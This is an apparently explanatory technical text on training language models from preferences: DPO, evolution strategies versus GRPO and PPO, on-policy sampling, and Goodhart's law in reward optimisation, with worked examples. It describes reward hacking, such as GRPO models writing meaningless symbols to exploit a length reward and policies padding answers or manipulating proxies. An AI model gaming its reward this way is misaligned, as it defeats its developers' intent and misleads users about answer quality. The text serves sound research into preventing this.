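The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Dropping the constant and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves an implicit reward:

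$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this implicit reward in it:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The policy acts as its own reward model, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of fixed texts, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient.

Training starts at the reference policy, where both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and an update doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The implicit rewards then differ by $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$, and the loss falls to 0.63. The rewards must differ by 1 to predict the preferred answer with 73% confidence, so the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If each answer has 100 tokens,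 changing each token's probability by about 5% is enough.

The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it approaches zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, which limits the runaway updates that negative weights can cause.

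### What the derivation assumes

The cancellation is exact, but it relies, as standard reward models do, on the Bradley-Terry model correctly describing people's choices. If labellers as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) say in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the model isn't reasonable for data that pools many people's judgements.

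The reference policy must also give every answer a probability above zero, which language models do. The network must be able to represent $\pi^*$, and training must find the minimum of the loss.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet, because the loss constrains only the answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to answers A, B and C, and people have compared only A with B.

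| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.33 nats |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9 | 1.79 nats |

Both policies have the same DPO loss, although the second gives answer C, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time. An algorithm that samples from its policy would soon draw C and incur the KL penalty for it. DPO would also distinguish the two policies if it had unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, but real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible answers. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Song and colleagues that, for this reason, offline methods such as DPO need better coverage than on-policy RLHF.

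### How DPO compared with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and they used a sentiment classifier both to generate the preferences and to score the results. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's score. Because that score gave PPO better information than the preferences gave DPO, PPO must have optimised the objective less well.

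The DPO paper also reports an experiment that used human comparisons of Reddit summaries to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

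The dialogue experiment has a weaker baseline. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their DPO policy, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO performed about as well. Later comparisons mostly favour on-policy methods. Swamy and colleagues list academic, industry and open-source studies from 2024 in which these methods beat purely offline ones.

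### Perturbing the weights

Evolution strategies don't need derivatives of the policy either. At each step the program makes $N$ copies of the model and adds random noise $\sigma\varepsilon_n$ to all the weights of copy $n$, where every entry of $\varepsilon_n$ is standard normal. It scores the output of each copy, giving rewards $R_n$, and moves the original weights towards the copies that did well:

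$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\, \varepsilon_n, \qquad Z_n = \frac{R_n - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Without the normalisation this is the score-function estimator again, applied to randomly drawn weights instead of randomly drawn tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big].$$

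The noise also smooths the reward in place of sampling. Even if the two-output model always gives its more probable answer, adding noise with $\sigma = 1$ to the weight gives the average reward a gradient of 0.40 at $\theta = 0$.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) showed that the method worked on Atari games and simulated robots and was easy to run in parallel, though it needed more data. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied it to whole language models, although researchers had long assumed that it could not search billions of weights. They used only 30 copies of the model per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. They saved memory by storing the random seeds instead of the noise, and saved more because the method needs no backpropagation.

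Their main test was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number using given numbers and basic arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 31.2% to 66.8%, while PPO reached 55.1% and GRPO at most 54.2%. Evolution strategies achieved the highest accuracy on all seven models with one set of hyperparameters, even though the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model. All methods used the same number of training evaluations.

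A program checks Countdown answers by rule, so the result says nothing directly about learning from people. It has also held up only in part. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu's code against a different implementation of GRPO:

| Countdown accuracy | Tested by | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
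| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qiu and colleagues | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored nearly three times as high in the second. Much of the original advantage of evolution strategies on that model therefore probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. Across two models and four tasks, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four points.

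*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found the opposite. On Qwen3-4B, 300 steps of evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks, scoring 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, extended the comparison to models of up to 32 billion parameters on maths. On one benchmark, evolution strategies typically outperformed reinforcement learning once each model had more than two attempts at a problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning had concentrated on fewer kinds of solution. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports broader coverage with evolution strategies than with GRPO.

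The method changes the model much more than it needs to. Each update is based on only thirty random directions in a space with billions of dimensions, so most of it is noise. Hoy and colleagues model this noise as a random walk, in which the squared distance from the starting weights grows as $\alpha^2 dT/N$ for learning rate $\alpha$, $d$ weights, $T$ steps and $N$ random directions. With $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and 100 steps on 4 billion weights, the formula predicts a distance of 87. They measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO.

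Some of this movement does harm, though much of it does little. After the model was trained on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a drop of about 10% on an older task with evolution strategies, while performance with GRPO stayed stable. In June 2026 Cognizant announced in *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* a version of evolution strategies from Qiu's laboratory that it says reduces this forgetting.

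Other researchers are making evolution strategies more efficient or combining them with policy gradients. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, tested compact perturbations on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) uses perturbed copies of the model only to generate varied answers. It scores the answers by majority vote and trains a student model on them with an advantage-weighted likelihood loss, which makes the method a borderline case of reinforcement learning.

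### Are evolution strategies harder to fool?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, with a reward that depended only on how close its answer was in length to the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would earn the full reward.

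Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this loophole by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. This happened with no KL penalty and with a weak one ($\beta = 0.01$), but not with the stronger penalties in the final comparison. Models trained with evolution strategies had no KL penalty and showed no hacking in four runs at each setting.

| Method | Mean reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed? |
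|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

Their explanation is that evolution strategies optimise the average reward across many slightly perturbed copies of a model. A trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights fails in most of the copies, so it adds little to that average. This is plausible for brittle tricks like the meaningless symbols, but it gives much less reason to expect protection from robust ones. If a reward model overrates long or flattering answers, slightly perturbed copies of a long-winded model will still be long-winded and score well.

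The experiment covers one model and one simple length rule, with no learned reward. Later work has weakened part of the case. Hoy and colleagues also found a lower KL divergence on Countdown itself (0.21 nats, against 0.38 for GRPO), but training on maths then shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats, against 0.01 for GRPO, so they conclude that the KL advantage is not universal. The conciseness task is still the only evidence for the claim about reward hacking, which Hoy, Abdi, Hayes and their colleagues did not test.

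### What fresh samples add

Training a reward model and then sampling against it often works better than fitting the comparisons directly with DPO. This is odd, because all the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the same comparisons. Its scores for new answers add no information about people, and some information may be lost in training the reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, chiefly that reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of rewards and that optimisation is perfect.

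They then compared the routes on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, keeping the setups as similar as possible. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons. For the on-policy version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest ranked formed a new training pair. Both versions used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters.

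Training on fresh samples still gave better results, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO, without any new human feedback. The win-rate gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data. The experiment used no PPO or other policy-gradient step, so the gain must come from the reward model and the new samples.

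Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Better control of the KL divergence can't fully explain the difference, because both versions used the same regulariser. More samples don't seem to make optimisation easier either, since nearly tripling the prompts for the on-policy version barely changed its win rate. However, separate reward models predicted held-out human choices better than the implicit reward models inside DPO policies, and they were better at choosing the best response in best-of-n sampling.

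The researchers' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Learning a simple judge takes less data, and reinforcement learning then searches only policies that are optimal for some simple judge, whereas offline DPO searches all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple judge.

If this is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and fresh samples improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Fresh samples gave no improvement in this case.

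### Why a policy is a poor judge

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) doubt that implicit reward models' weakness is explained by how hard it is to write a correct answer. They prove that such a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while being at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ times as likely as the reference policy to produce a correct answer. So if the reference policy almost never solves a problem, the trained one may still almost never solve it.

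They checked this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained as an implicit reward model, could not generate a single correct route, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new examples. A separate reward model did so 98.0% of the time.

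Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. A separate reward model computes its score from a hidden state, which may be similar for two answers that mean the same thing. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, so training that makes "Certainly" more likely as a first word makes "Sure" less likely, even if people like both equally.

Tests on six language models with up to 8 billion parameters fit this account. Separate reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. But implicit models did as well or better on maths and code, which the training data did not cover, so their weakness is specific to changes of wording rather than unfamiliar material in general.

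The two explanations are hard to separate with the evidence so far. Swamy and colleagues' exceptions fit both, because ROUGE-L rewards matching words and a two-word summary leaves little room for paraphrase, so a model that relies on wording should lose little on either task. The Hamiltonian result shows that a model can learn to judge without learning to write, but it doesn't measure how much human data each kind of judge needs, which is what Swamy and colleagues' argument depends on.

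### Does human feedback force reinforcement learning?

A model can learn from human feedback without reinforcement learning. DPO trains on human comparisons with backpropagation alone, and it targets the same objective as RLHF.

| Method | Derivative of the reward? | Derivative of the policy? | Scores for new answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | No | Yes | Yes |
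| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | No | No | Yes |
| PPO and GRPO | No | Yes | Yes |

To improve a policy on answers that no person has compared, a developer has to generate those answers and have something to score them. Once the model is learning from its own scored samples, the available methods are policy gradients or close relatives of them. The experiments on Reddit summaries suggest that training this way is worthwhile, at least where good answers are easier to judge than to produce. DPO on fresh samples was enough in those experiments, so they do not show that PPO or GRPO is necessary.

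Many developers still choose reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with GRPO, using a reward model that compares each answer with a fixed alternative. This worked better than scoring each answer separately, which confined the scores within each group to about a quarter of the reward range.

Changing the optimiser does not correct errors in the feedback. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that a system can exploit a scorer's mistakes through weight updates, selection or revised prompts. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar over-optimisation under DPO, which has no separate reward model.

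## Why does a high learned reward stop meaning a good answer?

Developers test a reward model on answers like those it learned from, most of which come from the policy before reward optimisation. Training against the reward model then shifts the policy towards answers that score highly, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. A reward function that is accurate on its training data may therefore still fail to produce the desired behaviour, as Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

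The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of how a useful reward model can mislead a policy. The version below changes Gans's proxy scores to make the effect easier to see. A policy can give one of three answers, A, B or C, to a prompt. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true reward, plus a bonus of 0.4 for an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, which only answer C has.

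| Answer | Probability before training | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The worst answer, C, has the highest proxy reward, but a developer would have trouble noticing this. Under the starting policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.82, and the reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from that policy. It misranks only pairs that include C.

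The mean true reward before training is

$$0.49 \times 0.9 + 0.49 \times 0.6 + 0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.743.$$

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, as in the derivation of DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, the three products are

$$0.49\,e^{5.4} \approx 108.5, \qquad 0.49\,e^{3.6} \approx 17.9, \qquad 0.02\,e^{6.4} \approx 12.0.$$

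Dividing by their sum of 138.5 gives probabilities of 0.784, 0.130 and 0.087, and the mean true reward rises to

$$0.784 \times 0.9 + 0.130 \times 0.6 + 0.087 \times 0.4 \approx 0.82.$$

With $\beta = 0.02$ the exponents are 27, 18 and 32. Dividing all three products by $e^{27}$ leaves 0.49 for A, 0.00006 for B and $0.02\,e^5 \approx 2.97$ for C. The probabilities are now 0.142 for A, almost zero for B and 0.858 for C, so the mean true reward is $0.142 \times 0.9 + 0.858 \times 0.4 \approx 0.47$.

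| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

The early gains come mostly from replacing B with A, which the reward model correctly scores higher. Once B is nearly gone, the score can only rise further by replacing A with C.

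The turning point follows from a property of exponential weights. As $\beta$ falls, the mean true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{true}]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(\text{true},\, \text{proxy}),$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy for that value of $\beta$. The covariance that matters is therefore the one under the current policy, while the developer measured it under the old one. In the example it turns negative near $\beta = 0.09$. By $\beta = 0.02$ the correlation is almost $-1$, and the reward model ranks nearly every pair of different answers from the new policy wrongly.

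C becomes more probable than A when

$$r_C - r_A > \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}.$$

A was 24.5 times as common as C, and the logarithm of 24.5 is 3.2, so C's lead of 0.1 is enough once $\beta$ is below 0.031. In Gans's own version the lead is only 0.02, so $\beta$ has to fall below about 0.006.

Training can make an overrated answer common even if the reference policy rarely writes it, because the reward lead this takes grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. If the reference policy writes an answer once in a million times, the answer needs to outscore a common one by about $13.8\beta$ to become equally likely, or 1.4 points at $\beta = 0.1$. Yet a ten-point error on that answer would add only 0.00001 to the reward model's average error. A dataset the size of InstructGPT's, with fewer than 300,000 ranked answers, would probably not contain the answer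 at all. Low training error therefore does not guarantee low regret, the gap between the best possible true reward and the policy's.

A policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak can still be better than it was at the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where a policy optimised for a correlated proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, the policy at $\beta = 0.05$ is over-optimised but not reward hacking, which starts at about $\beta = 0.042$.

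### Noise and extrapolation

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus noise. Suppose a policy writes a hundred summaries and the reward model's scores contain random errors, perhaps because labellers were inconsistent. The top-scoring summary is probably better than average, but an error probably also raised its score, so its true reward tends to be lower than the score suggests.

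If the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the proxy is $U = V + X$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u.$$

With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one that scores 6 has 3. The gap between the score and the expected true reward widens, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, because the fraction in front of $u$ is always positive. The same holds for exponential weights, under which the mean true reward rises to $\sigma_V^2/\beta$. This kind of noise wastes some of the optimisation but cannot by itself make the mean true reward fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak form of the law when errors are normal.

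*Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a noisy score. But discounting changes which answers the policy learns to write only when some scores are noisier than others, because discounting equally noisy scores leaves their order unchanged.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation moves outputs outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Suppose the true reward of an explanation with $k$ worked examples is $k - 0.1k^2$, because the first few help and later ones get in the way. Labellers have rated only explanations with zero to three examples, and the reward model fits a straight line to their ratings, $0.1 + 0.7k$.

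| Worked examples | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.1 |

On the labelled range, the line is never wrong by more than 0.1 and puts every pair in the right order. A policy that follows it improves until it writes five examples, then gets worse while its score keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version model insufficiency, because a simple rule stood in for a more complicated one. In their other version, the relationship changes past some boundary. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A reward model trained on ordinary prose could likewise give arbitrary scores to a page of repeated symbols.

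*Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. No number of tests on typical answers would have revealed the problem in the table.

### Causes and other agents

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the proxy without changing the goal, even though the two were correlated beforehand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to use length as a sign of quality, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

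Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting among existing cases from intervening to change them. Picking the longest of several ordinary answers is selection, and it still tends to pick an informative one, because the information is what made the answer long. A policy that learns to pad its answers is intervening, since it adds length without adding information. Length predicted quality fairly well in the data, and would have continued to do so if nobody had trained a policy on it.

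In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the reward to serve their own goals. Suppose a company learns that a chatbot's reward model favours answers that cite detailed product comparisons. The company could publish comparisons for the chatbot to quote, all recommending its own product. Quoting them would raise the chatbot's scores but make its advice worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly invented story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training on a reward is similar, because the reward shapes the policy, which may then raise its score in a way the designers had not considered. It is debatable whether that makes the policy an agent with different goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the term "adversarial" to a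 policy that actively manipulates the proxy. It describes its 2022 models as incapable of this and warns that the trends it measured might not hold for models that are capable of it.

### When large errors are not rare enough

The reassuring result about noise depends on how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases. Under a normal distribution, this happens extremely fast. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

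Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within that divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a small enough divergence has almost the same mean true reward as the reference policy. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the answers get no better, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

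A policy can raise the average error in the learned reward by very occasionally writing an extreme answer. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy raises that probability to $1/t^{0.8}$ and otherwise behaves as before. The last column gives the largest rise in average error possible at the same KL divergence if the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1.

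| $t$ | Answers with an error above $t$ | Rise in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) | Largest rise with a normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

Increasing $t$ raises the score and lowers the penalty. If the error is independent of the true reward, none of the increase in score comes from better answers.

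Selecting only answers that score above a high threshold has a similar result. Kwa and colleagues show that, under slightly stronger conditions, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Independent noise can therefore make the true reward fall, provided the noise is not normally distributed.

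Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the mean true reward without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found for 1% of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03, but the sequence is so improbable that this would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats. The exploit is therefore useless under a KL penalty.

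These tests are mildly reassuring, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. The theorem proves only that bad policies with high scores exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence than to find the exploit that gets a high score with almost no divergence.

Light tails do not help much if the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true reward $V$ is standard normal and the proxy equals $V$, except that answers with $V$ between -1 and 1 also get a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. About one answer in a billion has a true reward of 6 or more, while about one in 740 of the answers in that middle range gets an error of at least 6. Almost all answers with a very high score are therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues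 suspect that a dependence like this explains why experiments find over-optimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

### Is any proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could rule out these failures altogether. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if two policies exist that the proxy and the true reward put in opposite orders:

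$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no increase in expected proxy reward can ever lower the expected true reward.

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can fail this test. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy rewards are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4. A policy that always writes B has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.6. A policy that writes A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time has a proxy reward of 0.58 and a true reward of 0.55. Switching from B to the mixture therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

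Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable. If all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank them identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. Apart from that exception, the proxy for a single prompt must be the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. This is because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers. If two non-constant linear functions are not related in this way, some change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other.

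The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, but not if we consider only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. If the robot's choices are deterministic, a proxy that rewards cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two.

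They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The first half follows closely from the theorem, but the second goes too far. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training never moves from one to the other. In the example with perfect ranking, fully maximising the proxy leads to A, the best answer. Perfect ranking also means that the covariance between proxy and true reward cannot be negative under any policy, so lowering $\beta$ never reduces the true reward. Optimising this proxy with a KL penalty of any strength is therefore safe, even though the proxy is hackable.

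Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts strange behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even if training is unlikely to produce that behaviour. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. Their practical advice is more moderate than their conclusion, as they suggest using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

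### Why the true reward often rises first

Karwowski and colleagues study the path a policy takes during optimisation. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give a concise correct answer, a wrong answer or a padded correct answer. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, and their proxy rewards are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same one of these answers.

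Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest shifts probability from the wrong answer to both correct ones. When the wrong answer's probability reaches zero, the policy is on an edge of the triangle, with a probability of 0.47 for the concise answer and 0.53 for the padded one. The mean true reward has risen from 0.57 to 0.79. The policy can now raise the proxy further only by moving along the edge towards the padded answer, which lowers the mean true reward to 0.70.

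For tasks with many steps, the triangle becomes a shape with more dimensions, but the explanation is the same. Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two rewards as the angle between their directions of steepest increase. If the policy starts inside the shape, an angle below 90 degrees guarantees that the true reward rises at first. Each time the path meets a boundary, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely with smaller angles, but it can still happen, as it does in the example, where the angle is only about 20 degrees.

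Researchers tested how often optimising an imperfect proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. They used small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems, with randomly generated rewards, and saw this pattern in 19.3% of 30,400 results. That frequency depends on the mix of environments and rewards they chose, so it is not an estimate for language models. However, many imperfect proxies caused no drop even under strong optimisation.

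The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If a developer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below

$$\sin(\theta) \times \text{(length of the proxy's direction vector)}.$$

In the triangle the threshold is 0.22. The gain is 0.62 on the way to the edge and 0.07 along it, so the rule stops exactly where the true reward peaks. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops early enough to prevent a drop for any true reward within the angle, and most of those rewards would have kept rising. Developers also usually don't know the angle, although expert judgements of true reward could help to estimate it.

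### Errors that do no harm

Steepest ascent across the triangle treats rare and common answers alike, but a policy gradient does not. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, published in April, study which answers gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, each answer $y$ has its own logit $z_y$, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

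where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\bar r$ is its current average. An error has little influence if the policy rarely writes the answer. It is also usually harmless if the answer still scores below the average, because the policy then moves away from the answer anyway. The main exception is when the underrated answer was the best one available.

In the three-answer example where C is overrated, A's logit initially grows about 11 times as fast as C's. Without a KL penalty, exact gradient training would first concentrate on A and shift to C much later, so a developer who stopped in between would not see the shift.

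The theorem on rare answers applies only to a fixed training time $T$. It guarantees that training on the proxy and on the true reward will produce nearly the same policy if the wrongly scored answers are rare enough at the start. For feature vectors of length 1, their maximum starting probability shrinks in proportion to $e^{-10T}$. If errors are at most 1 point and the policies may differ by 1%, that probability must be below about one in a million for $T = 1$ and below one in 20 billion for $T = 2$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more common errors may also be harmless. The theorem is consistent with the earlier calculation about a one-in-a-million answer because that calculation described the best policy under the penalty, however long training takes to reach it.

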